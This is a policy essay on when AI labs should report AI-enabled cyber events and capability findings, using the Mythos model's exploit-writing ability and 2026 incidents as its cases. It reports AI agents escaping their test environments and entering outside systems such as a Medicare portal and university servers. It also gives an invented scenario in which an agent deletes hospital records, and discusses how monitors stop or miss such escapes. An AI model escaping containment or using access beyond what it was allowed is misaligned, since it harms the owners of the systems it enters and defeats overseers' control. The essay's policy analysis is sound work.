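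The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

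*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Glasswing's partners had published far more flaws than usual, but they had also spent far more on looking for them. In curl, which other AI tools had reportedly scanned already, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

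So Anthropic was right about exploits but may have overstated the advance in finding flaws. An outside group was able to assess the two claims separately about two months after the announcement, using mostly public evidence.

### Where existing proposals draw the line

President Biden's 2023 executive order required labs to report test results whether or not anyone had been harmed. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. According to Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The size of the training run triggered the requirement, so a lab did not have to judge whether a result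 was alarming before reporting it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic tested Mythos.

Kolt and colleagues propose that labs report evidence of dangerous capabilities, including cyber capabilities useful for both attack and defence, in the same category as incidents and near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive these reports, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how a lab builds its models. A lab would receive other labs' reports only if it contributed its own. The proposal is more specific about who should receive reports than about how dangerous a capability must be before a lab reports it.

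The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed an early-warning scheme in 2024 that deals with this by adding a coordinator. Developers and other finders would send evidence of dual-use capabilities to the coordinator, who would pass noteworthy reports to agencies and companies able to respond. The reporting threshold can then be low, because the coordinator decides which reports deserve attention. The scheme depends on the coordinator having enough skilled staff, a requirement that is hard to meet when CISA has lost more than a third of its workforce.

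Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases the threshold on the lab's own argument that its model is safe. Before releasing a frontier model, the lab would write a "national security case" with claims and evidence that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, which the lab would have to report within 24 hours of discovery. One such claim is that the model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Anthropic's engineers disproved this claim for Mythos overnight.

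But they did so before release, and Ortega's proposal covers only models that a lab has deployed publicly. Ortega notes that labs could in principle write such cases for internal models too. With that extension, the rule would have covered Mythos if Anthropic had made the claim. A lab could avoid many reports by basing its case on its safeguards and claiming nothing about the model's abilities, so a regulator would have to review the case before relying on it as a threshold.

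*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would call for one immediately, before anyone confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

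They would justify acting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the risk and the resulting harm. Mythos met the last condition because Anthropic knew what the model could do but not which hospitals or banks ran the flawed software. The other two conditions are doubtful while a lab restricts access to a model, but become more plausible as release approaches or if somebody steals the weights.

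Gomez and colleagues accept that testing may reveal a risk, but they do not apply these triggers to test results because they think the question of escalation arises when the risk appears in actual use. The smallpox precedent supports them, because the country reporting smallpox already has a sick person. A laboratory that discovers how to make a virus spread more easily would be a closer comparison with Mythos. Gomez and colleagues' separate criterion for near misses would lead only to an alert. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that this criterion is for failures that matter to other developers or countries, and a successful test of a model in a container is not obviously a failure.

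### What Washington proposed after Mythos

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that the director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, and that the order creates no licence or approval requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, labs may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

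A secret threshold is hard for labs to train or test around. But a lab cannot apply it alone, so it has to suspect that its model is dangerous before it knows to ask whether the model crosses the threshold. The order therefore gives labs a useful place to send a finding, but it does not define clearly what counts as one.

The Commerce Department also placed export restrictions on Mythos and its publicly available derivative, Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the think tank AEI. AEI sees the June order and these restrictions as signs of a shift towards informal licensing.

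Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 25 June, a capability discovery could be reportable even if it had no victim. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says that developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would also have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

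### Reasons to require a report

The most practical reason to make such a discovery reportable is that it gives defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic announced Mythos, nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and Epoch AI thought that wide access to such a model would force defenders to patch much faster. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, other labs' models would probably catch up by about November. A warning in March would have given a hospital or water company most of that time to replace old systems and speed up its updates.

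Software makers already learn about individual flaws through coordinated disclosure, and they can fix them without a regulator's help. In the meantime, a government can use a notice of a new capability to warn other organisations at risk, most of which don't write software and never receive those private reports. They need to know that attacks are about to become cheaper, even if nobody can yet tell them which flaw an attacker will use. A government can also ask other labs whether their models are close to the same level.

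Another reason is that only the lab can report the finding. CIRCIA relies on victims to report, and a test has no victim. Ortega points out that incident rules in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms cover near misses or early signs of harm. A capability finding is at least as informative as many of those, though it shows what could happen rather than that a safeguard has failed. These rules weigh against the view that the state has no claim on the information because the lab has done nothing wrong and its test results are commercially valuable.

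The lab may also be the only party that knows about the capability. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for a month before the leak made its existence public. The company then told officials, though no law required it to. It decided whom to brief and who got access, and the agency responsible for warning infrastructure operators went without the model for months. One could argue that Anthropic's voluntary disclosure shows a duty is unnecessary, but a law would matter most for a lab that might have kept quiet because it had a weaker product, worse relations with the government or a rival about to launch.

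### Objections to a duty

A capability has no obvious moment of discovery. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos would be very capable in general. Its staff began using the model in February, the team wrote exploits over the following weeks, and at some point somebody decided the model was too dangerous to sell. A reporting clock could start at any of these events. The model also changed during that time. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

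Incident rules have the same difficulty, as OpenAI's ignored alerts in July showed, but it may be easier to solve for capabilities. Tests produce dated records, so the reporting period can start with the first recorded result that meets a written criterion. OpenAI's August notice about Astra shows that a lab can apply a written definition quickly.

The dependence on testing is harder to fix. The AI Security Institute let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in each simulated attack, and performance was still improving at that limit. Anthropic's system card likewise describes the results of other outside tests as lower bounds. Two labs could have equally dangerous models and get different results because one spent ten times as much on testing. A rule can make results comparable by setting a minimum test and budget and requiring a notice to state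 both. But no test can prove that a model would fail if somebody tried harder, so a regulator should not take the absence of a notice as proof that a model lacks the capability.

Notices could also leak, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from even a short one which lab to steal from. Mythos's existence leaked before Anthropic was ready to announce it. Kolt and colleagues therefore say that any government body receiving reports must be able to protect sensitive information. The notice can also leave out the most dangerous material. An official can understand that a model wrote a working exploit without having the exploit, and a lab could supply hashes, as Anthropic did, to prove later what it had at the time.

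The objection that there would be too many reports is weaker for capability discoveries than for incidents or flaws. Mythos alone produced thousands of vulnerability reports, but its ability to produce them would require only one notice. There are few frontier labs, and each releases a handful of major models a year. Volume would become a problem only if the rule counted every improvement, because nearly every new model beats the last one at something.

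### When the warning is also an advertisement

When a lab says its model is too dangerous to sell, it is also claiming to have built the most powerful model. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) recalls hearing in the spring from a Senate staffer about a Capitol Hill rumour that Anthropic's warnings were just very good marketing. Thallam does not take a side. An engineer can sincerely believe that a new model is a remarkable threat, but nobody can prove or refute the claim beforehand, so outsiders depend on the people who built it.

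Thallam goes on to argue that whether Mythos lived up to its publicity turned out not to matter for safety. The summer's failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were enough to show what needed fixing, and Thallam blames them on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. Thallam suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. This is a good argument for reporting incidents first, because an intrusion leaves logs and a victim who can contradict the lab, whereas a prediction of catastrophe can remain unproven for years and still help sell the product.

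The argument is also less convincing against reporting capabilities. People can test whether Mythos completes a simulated attack or writes a working exploit, even though nobody can check in advance whether it would cause a disaster. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI did much of this testing within weeks or months. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the case with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless. The fear about Mythos was specific, which also made it easier to test.

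A reporting rule can use that difference by accepting only specific, repeatable results and letting the government rerun the test. Keeping notices confidential would also help, because a notice that customers and investors never see has little publicity value. A lab could still boast publicly that it had filed one, so the law might reasonably forbid labs from mentioning notices in advertising.

### Three ways to report a finding

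A legislature that wants to know about capability discoveries could extend the definition of an incident, require a separate notice, or rely on the periodic reports that labs already write. The dates in the table below assume that incident reports and notices are due within seven days and that Anthropic had its decisive result by mid-March, which is consistent with partners having used Mythos for several weeks by 7 April.

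| | Incident report | Capability notice | Periodic report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An event | A test result | A date or a release |
| When a government would have heard about Mythos | Late March at the latest | Late March at the latest | As late as mid-June on a quarterly schedule |
| What it describes | Victim, harm, cause and repair | The test, its cost, the success rate and who has access | All relevant results, with the lab's reasoning |
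| Main weakness | Most questions do not apply | Somebody must define the capability | Urgent findings can wait |

Extending the definition of an incident to cover capability discoveries would be quick, because the deadlines and the receiving office already exist. Moran's bill comes close to this by putting capabilities and incidents under the same seven-day reporting duty. But an official reading a report on Mythos would find no victim to contact, no damage to assess and no root cause to remove. And if discoveries and break-ins were counted together and the total doubled, nobody could tell from it whether models had attacked more systems or labs had tested more models.

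Periodic reports give the fullest picture, and because they are due on fixed dates, they avoid arguments about when a discovery happened. They work well for gradual progress, but they delay information, as California's risk summaries and the EU's Model Reports do. Mythos's exploits went from rare to routine in a single generation of models, which is too fast for a quarterly schedule to be safe.

A separate notice best suits a sudden change like that, with periodic reports covering the rest. It can be short, because the full results will follow. It can also go to different people than an incident report, which should reach the victim and whoever investigates. A capability notice should go first to an agency that can test the model, such as the NSA or the Commerce Department's centre, and then to the agency that warns infrastructure operators. The drawback is that labs would have another form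 to complete and another definition to argue about.

### A sample trigger, tested on Mythos

A law on capability notices could use a trigger like this:

A developer must send a capability notice within seven days of the first recorded test result showing that one of its models, released or not, can do either of the following with no expert help after the initial instruction:

- find previously unknown flaws in at least three widely used, fully updated products, and write working exploits for them
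- take over a simulated company network that has active defenders, starting from a single foothold

The result counts regardless of who ran the test or whether the model's safeguards were on. The developer must submit one notice for each of the two capabilities, and an update before giving a wider group access to a model with either capability.

The notice would name the model and describe the test, its budget, the success rate and the people with access. It would mention the kinds of product affected but leave out details of unpatched flaws. Results obtained without safeguards should count because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards.

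Mythos easily meets the first condition, since it could exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It does not meet the second on the evidence published in April, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. Anthropic's notice would have been due by late March, around the time it seems to have been briefing officials anyway, so here the rule would mainly have changed who received the warning and what it had to contain. CISA would have had a written account of the tests, and a government tester could have started from the same facts as Anthropic.

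Opus 4.6's results would not have required a notice. It wrote two exploits in several hundred attempts, both for flaws in a single product whose maker has since fixed them. Requiring exploits for three products screens out lucky results like these, though the number is a judgement and a regulator might prefer two or five.

A routine benchmark gain falls well below the threshold for a reportable event. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on it and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65, a difference that belongs in a periodic report if anywhere. Even Mythos's 0.83 would not be reportable by itself, because the test's vulnerabilities are already known. The same applies to Mythos's result on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where it solved every challenge it attempted.

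Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is a closer case. Epoch AI describes it as modestly better than the first version at cyber tasks, so Anthropic would not need to send a new notice for the first capability. But Fable 5, the derivative of Mythos, was publicly available, and Anthropic would have had to send an update before expanding access so widely. The update would explain which safeguards restricted the public's use of the capability, probably what an official would most want to know.

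The draft would not require a notice for a model that finds thousands of flaws cheaply but can't write exploits. This gap could matter because skilled attackers could write the exploits themselves. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that some models before Mythos were already good at finding flaws. A rule covering that ability would have produced earlier warnings, but from more labs and about a much less distinct change.

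The trigger would also become less useful over time. Once each leading lab has sent its notice about models exploiting unknown flaws, the first condition will produce only updates and notices from newcomers. The second condition is meant to stay useful for longer. The AI Security Institute is planning tests on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which could provide a standard way to measure it. A regulator would need the power to add conditions as models improve, without waiting for a legislature to amend the law.

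## How the threshold changes what labs look for and disclose

A regulator hears of an AI-enabled cyber event from a lab only if the lab looks for it, classifies it and chooses to report it. Reporting rules usually address only the last of these decisions, but they also change the lab's incentives in the other two.

OpenAI made the decisions separately in 2026. It chose to search billions of old runs, and might otherwise never have learned that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. In late June, its staff saw an alert about agents misbehaving and decided it was no reason to stop the test. Staff who don't consider something an incident are unlikely to ask whom they should tell about it.

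### A simple model of the decision to report

Suppose a lab knows that its agent has entered another company's server. Reporting this will cost the lab an amount R, which covers lawyers, staff time, lost customers and any legal claims that the report makes easier to bring. If the lab keeps quiet, there is a chance p that someone else exposes the event. Exposure would add a cost A, made up of the claims and lost business that follow once the event is known, plus any fine and loss of trust for having hidden it. A lab that cares only about money reports when

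R < p × A

Reporting costs less than silence when the chance of exposure is above R/A. The only real figure used here is part of A, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The $5 million cost of reporting and the $20 million cost of exposure before any fine are invented.

| Rule | R | A | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine for silence | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
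| California's maximum fine | $5 million | $21 million | 24% |
| New York's maximum for later violations | $5 million | $23 million | 22% |
| California's fine, plus a safe harbour that halves R | $2.5 million | $21 million | 12% |
| EU maximum of 3% of turnover, for a lab with $10 billion | $5 million | $320 million | Under 2% |

On these figures California's fine hardly matters. Halving the cost of reporting moves the break-even point about ten times as far.

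The model helps explain why labs delay disclosure, although no lab calculates p exactly and labs have disclosed events that no law required them to. A lab can wait, learn more about the event and see whether anyone else notices. Constantin writes that AI companies often disclosed the summer's breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Some evidence also suggests that companies respond to the chance of exposure. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.6 per cent in the month outsiders revealed a withheld one. The researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already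 think there is a 40 per cent chance that one has happened. Part of the difference in share prices probably reflects severity, since managers had more reason to hide the worst attacks, which is a problem for a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure.

### A duty based on knowledge can discourage looking

If a lab has to report an event only once it knows about it, the lab can avoid the duty by not looking. Two more invented figures illustrate this. Finding an event early is worth $3 million to the lab, because it can then fix the fault. If the lab never looked and an outsider exposes the event, the lab pays only $8 million, because nobody can fine it for hiding something it did not know about. The example assumes a 20 per cent chance of exposure.

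Under California's fine, staying silent about a known event costs a lab an average of $4.2 million (20 per cent of $21 million). Reporting it costs $5 million, so the lab would not report the events it found. Looking for them is still just worthwhile. For each event it finds, the lab gains $3 million from the repair and avoids an expected loss of $1.6 million from the event being exposed without its knowledge. After subtracting the $4.2 million cost of silence, the lab is $0.4 million ahead, before the cost of the search.

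Raising the fine to the EU level would lead the lab to report everything it found, at a cost of $5 million per report. But it would also give the lab a reason not to look, because looking would now leave it $0.4 million worse off. If a safe harbour then halved the cost of reporting, the lab would gain $2.1 million from looking.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012) reached a similar result in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a duty to disclose gives consumers more of the information companies already have. But companies may investigate risks more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad findings to themselves.

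Few frontier labs would stop testing their models to avoid reporting, because they need to know whether the models work, among other reasons. A lab would more likely keep its logs for a shorter time, review only a sample of runs, or end a test early. Under the capability notice sketched in the previous section, for example, a lab whose model had written exploits for two widely used products could stop before trying a third. A required minimum test would partly prevent this, and a duty to keep and review logs would partly prevent labs from overlooking incidents.

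### A harm trigger gives lawyers more to dispute

The harm triggers in the EU AI Act and California's law require someone to decide what caused the harm, which can be hard. In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died. Prosecutors investigated whether the attackers were responsible and concluded that they could not prove the delay had caused her death. If a lab's model had carried out that attack, the lab would have had to decide within days whether the attack caused her death, probably without seeing any medical records, and its lawyers would have known that the family could quote its conclusion in court.

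State laws on data breaches avoid most of this problem because their usual trigger is unauthorised access to personal data. Many states, however, let a company skip the notice if it decides that harm is unlikely, which brings back some of the argument about consequences. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared identity theft reports across US states between 2002 and 2009, as states adopted the laws at different times. They estimated that adoption cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. That benefit is modest, and the study did not measure how many breaches companies found or concealed.

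A company can relabel an event even when the access trigger is clear. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, as if they were researchers who had reported a flaw, and told the public a year later. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

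US securities rules more openly leave the classification to the company. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it was material, a decision they had to make "without unreasonable delay". Some companies then used the new disclosure category for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked them to use a different category for those incidents so that investors could tell which incidents were material. A vague threshold can therefore also lead to too many reports, at least where companies face more legal risk from staying silent than from disclosing.

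These rules may soon matter to Anthropic, which has filed for a stock-market listing, according to Hoefer. But they concern incidents affecting a company's own systems, so they would rarely cover an agent's intrusion into someone else's systems.

### Limited immunity in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

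NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension. The ten days run from the violation or from when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots with a violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports under this arrangement.

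Denmark gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law made it an offence for aviation staff not to report safety events, but kept their reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment. Denmark's air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Controllers can't have made sixty times as many mistakes, so most of the increase must have come from events they would not have reported before.

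Neither figure proves that flying became safer, and labs differ from pilots in what they risk by reporting. A pilot's report mostly puts the pilot at risk, whereas a lab's report may expose the lab to claims from victims in several countries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that a single system can rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the threat of fines deters people from volunteering information. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining different kinds of reporting.

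Collecting reports from more than one kind of witness also helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. A bird strike seldom embarrasses the person reporting it, so this capture rate is probably close to the best case.

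### What a lab risks by reporting its agent's intrusion

The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If a company's agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it. Under the Justice Department's December guidance, unplanned behaviour by a model is likewise not criminal by itself. A lab that knew its agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue would have a weaker defence.

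Victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the lab had failed to take reasonable care, and the best evidence would be in the lab's own logs. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

One option is strict liability, under which the lab pays for the damage however careful it was. One argument for it is that Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests and no practical way to judge whether the precautions were adequate. Another is that it would give labs a strong reason to contain their agents. The objection is that every report would be an admission that the lab owes money.

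In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability removes the reason to hide a risk because the company pays for the harm either way. This holds only if the victim can trace the harm to the company, which Hugging Face couldn't do until OpenAI came forward. Strict liability would therefore work best if labs paid less when they identified themselves and much more when they didn't.

The discount can be partial. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a regulator can charge people who report themselves roughly the average penalty they would face if they stayed silent. In the California example with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, that average is $4.2 million. Cutting the cost of reporting from $5 million to just below $4.2 million would therefore make reporting cheaper on average than silence, and the lab would still pay most of the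 original amount.

### The White House offers to limit liability

The White House moved from threats to incentives within about a month. In October, just after Anthropic itself disclosed its models' visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force warned labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. Another lab could have concluded from the warning that candour would hurt it.

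金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, relays an unnamed official's account of a closed meeting on 12 November. According to the official, members of the Force asked agencies to limit, for 12 months or longer, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report serious incidents. The official said the old standards for acting against companies might be outdated and discourage them from sharing information.

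The administration's public account was narrower, describing ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) stresses that these were possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection.

Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, relays a Bloomberg report that, under a memo dated 7 December, agencies are to spend the next year encouraging companies to report threats voluntarily, including incidents they have no duty to disclose. Agencies should also propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

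The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats, and it is due to expire on 11 December. In September the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that the law's renewal or expiry could change how companies weigh the risks of disclosure. Even if Congress renews it, a lab's account of what its own agent did to someone else may not fit a law written mainly for sharing signs of attack and ways to defend against them.

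None of this protects a lab much yet. Federal agencies can hold back their own enforcement, but they can't stop a victim from suing, a state attorney general from investigating or Australia from prosecuting. The 12-month limit is also a problem, because an intrusion reported now could still be in court in 2029. If regulatory action made up $1 million of the $5 million cost of reporting, removing it would lower the break-even chance of exposure under California's fine from 24 to 19 per cent, which would help only in borderline cases.

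Critics of safe harbours worry that a careless lab could escape punishment by filing a report. Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting the report but leaving the conduct it describes open to punishment, as CIRCIA does for victims. Regulators could still act on logs and other evidence they obtained independently. Immunity from penalties could be narrower than the protection for reports, as in aviation, and exclude serious harm, deliberate violations and labs that repeat the same mistake.

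### Confidential reports and near misses

In its September brief, GovAI proposes that labs report near misses and internal incidents. These may leave no evidence outside the lab, so the chance that an unreported one is exposed is low. If that chance is 2 per cent, staying silent under California's maximum fine costs a lab $420,000 on average, and the lab would report only if doing so were almost free. A huge fine could persuade the lab to report, but it would also discourage it from looking for incidents. GovAI's proposal would therefore work much better if near-miss reports were cheap to file and carried little legal risk.

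Making near-miss reports confidential reduces the commercial damage to labs and keeps details of unpatched flaws away from attackers. But removing names protects a frontier lab much less than it protects a pilot reporting a near miss, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier labs, so competitors might recognise a lab from the description alone. Confidentiality also lets a lab or a government hide something embarrassing. A rule could keep near-miss reports confidential and still require labs to notify anyone whose system their agents had entered.

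### Making silence and ignorance more expensive

A duty to monitor removes much of the reward for not looking. Suppose a lab that ignored this duty would pay $25 million, instead of $8 million, if an event came to light. In the earlier example with the EU-sized fine, the lab would then be $3 million better off for each event it looked for and found, even without a safe harbour.

Federal prosecutors are already moving slightly in this direction. In its guidance, the Justice Department expects companies to have rigorous controls that detect problems quickly, according to Smalley. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that prosecutors will use the guidance to assess companies' compliance programmes, and that officials highlighted real-time monitoring and independent testing.

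Monitoring customers' agents closely means reading customers' work, some of it confidential. A legal minimum for monitoring may also become the most that a lab is willing to do, and rules written around one kind of log could be out of date within a year. It would be safer to start with a lab's internal tests, where customer privacy is less of an issue and several of the worst events of 2026 began.

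Penalties for late reports can discourage reporting, because a lab that has missed the deadline already owes the fine and may stay silent in the hope that nobody finds out. The fine should therefore start low, rise with each week of delay, and stay far below the penalty for concealment. A lab that finds a three-month-old intrusion in its logs would then still be better off reporting it that day. A short deadline with a heavy fine could also produce a flood of precautionary reports, unless the first notice can be brief and provisional.

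Whistleblower protection makes events more likely to be exposed, including those with no outside victim. California's SB 53 already provides some protection. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. It also has a section on federalising state laws on model development, so its protections might replace California's instead of adding to them.

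An employee who sees only part of an investigation may mistake an authorised test for a cover-up, or reveal a flaw before anyone can fix it. A confidential channel for reporting to the government would reduce both risks. Managers might also respond to the threat of whistleblowers by telling fewer people about an investigation and writing less down. The outside auditors planned under the White House accord would make that harder if they could see the original logs.

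## What regulators would learn under each threshold

Regulators can use reports of AI-enabled cyber events to respond to emergencies, warn other possible targets, spot trends, or judge whether labs' safeguards work. Each use needs a different threshold. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to state the outcome they want and choose thresholds to suit it.

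Emergency responders need a few reports, quickly, about events that are doing damage or are about to. If an agent is deleting a hospital's records, officials need to see that report before hundreds of others about failed escapes. A harm trigger suits this use if it also covers imminent harm.

To warn other targets, regulators need reports of unauthorised access. Even if an agent enters a company's server without damaging it, the break-in shows which flaw or stolen password works, and other companies with the same weakness can fix it. If companies report only serious harm, agents may have been using the method for months before regulators learn of it.

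Regulators need a lower threshold to detect trends, because it gives them more cases to count. If serious cases average five a year and happen independently, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one year in eight. A regulator who saw five cases one year and eight the next could not tell whether the underlying rate had changed. With about 800 near misses a year, a change of roughly a tenth would be larger than chance usually produces. AI events are not fully independent, because one badly built test can produce dozens, so in practice the change would have to be larger.

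To judge safeguards, a regulator has to see where they worked as well as where they failed. If agents try to leave their test environments 100 times and monitors stop 90 of those attempts, an access trigger produces reports only on the other 10. The regulator also needs capability findings, because a container that held last year's model may not hold a newer model that can write its own exploits.

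### An invented year at five labs

Suppose five labs know of 1,006 events in one year and report everything the rule requires. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of event | Number | Regulator's hours per report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | 6 | 40 |
| Near miss | 820 | 1 |
| Unauthorised access without serious harm | 175 | 10 |
| Serious harm | 5 | 200 |

Three of the events involve the same escape route, a server that supplies software packages. In March, an agent at one lab finds this way out of its test, but a monitor stops it. In June, an agent at a second lab gets out the same way and reads files at a university. In September, an agent at a third lab uses the route to reach a hospital and deletes its appointment records, and patients miss urgent treatment. The regulator first hears of the problem in March under a near-miss trigger, in June under an access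 trigger, and in September under a harm trigger.

The other four cases of serious harm had different causes. One followed an earlier break-in by the same method, and another followed only near misses. The only warning before the third was a lab's finding that its model could take over a common type of industrial controller. The fourth had no warning. So a regulator could have received some earlier warning in four of the year's five cases of serious harm.

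In the table below, each trigger also covers every kind of event more serious than the one it is named after.

| Trigger | Reports | Regulator's hours | Warnings missed, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 5 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Unauthorised access | 180 | 2,750 | 2 |
| Near miss | 1,000 | 3,570 | 1 |
| Capability finding | 1,006 | 3,810 | 0 |

Moving from a harm trigger to an access trigger produces 36 times as many reports but less than three times the work, and it halves the number of missed warnings. Adding near misses brings in another 820 reports and adds less work than the previous step, but only because each report takes an hour. If each took ten hours, the near-miss trigger would require 10,950 hours, or more than six full-time officials instead of about two. The length of the form can therefore matter as much as the threshold. The capability notices add little work because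 there are only six.

These hours don't include the labs' own work, which could well take more time. CISA expected industry to bear slightly more than half the cost of CIRCIA.

Regulators could also receive a warning and miss its importance. The March report is one of 820, and an official with an hour to spend on it might conclude only that the monitor had worked. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to score the severity of near misses as well as incidents, which would help officials decide what to read first. But a lab could easily give the March event a low score, since nothing got out. The report might become useful only after the June break-in, when an official searching for other events involving package servers would find it and see that two labs had the same problem.

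### Why the ratio of near misses to accidents is unreliable

The invented proportions are loosely based on a hospital study, cited by Wei and Heim, in which less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 per cent caused none. The example treats unauthorised access as the equivalent of minor harm, which is debatable. A patient who takes the wrong pill and feels fine is more like an agent that enters a server and does no damage than an agent that a monitor stopped.

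Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. The hospital study implies only four or five harmless incidents for each harmful one. If the higher ratio applied to the 180 break-ins and serious harms in the example, there would be 54,000 near misses, and spending an hour reading each report would occupy more than 30 officials. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the true one for AI agents.

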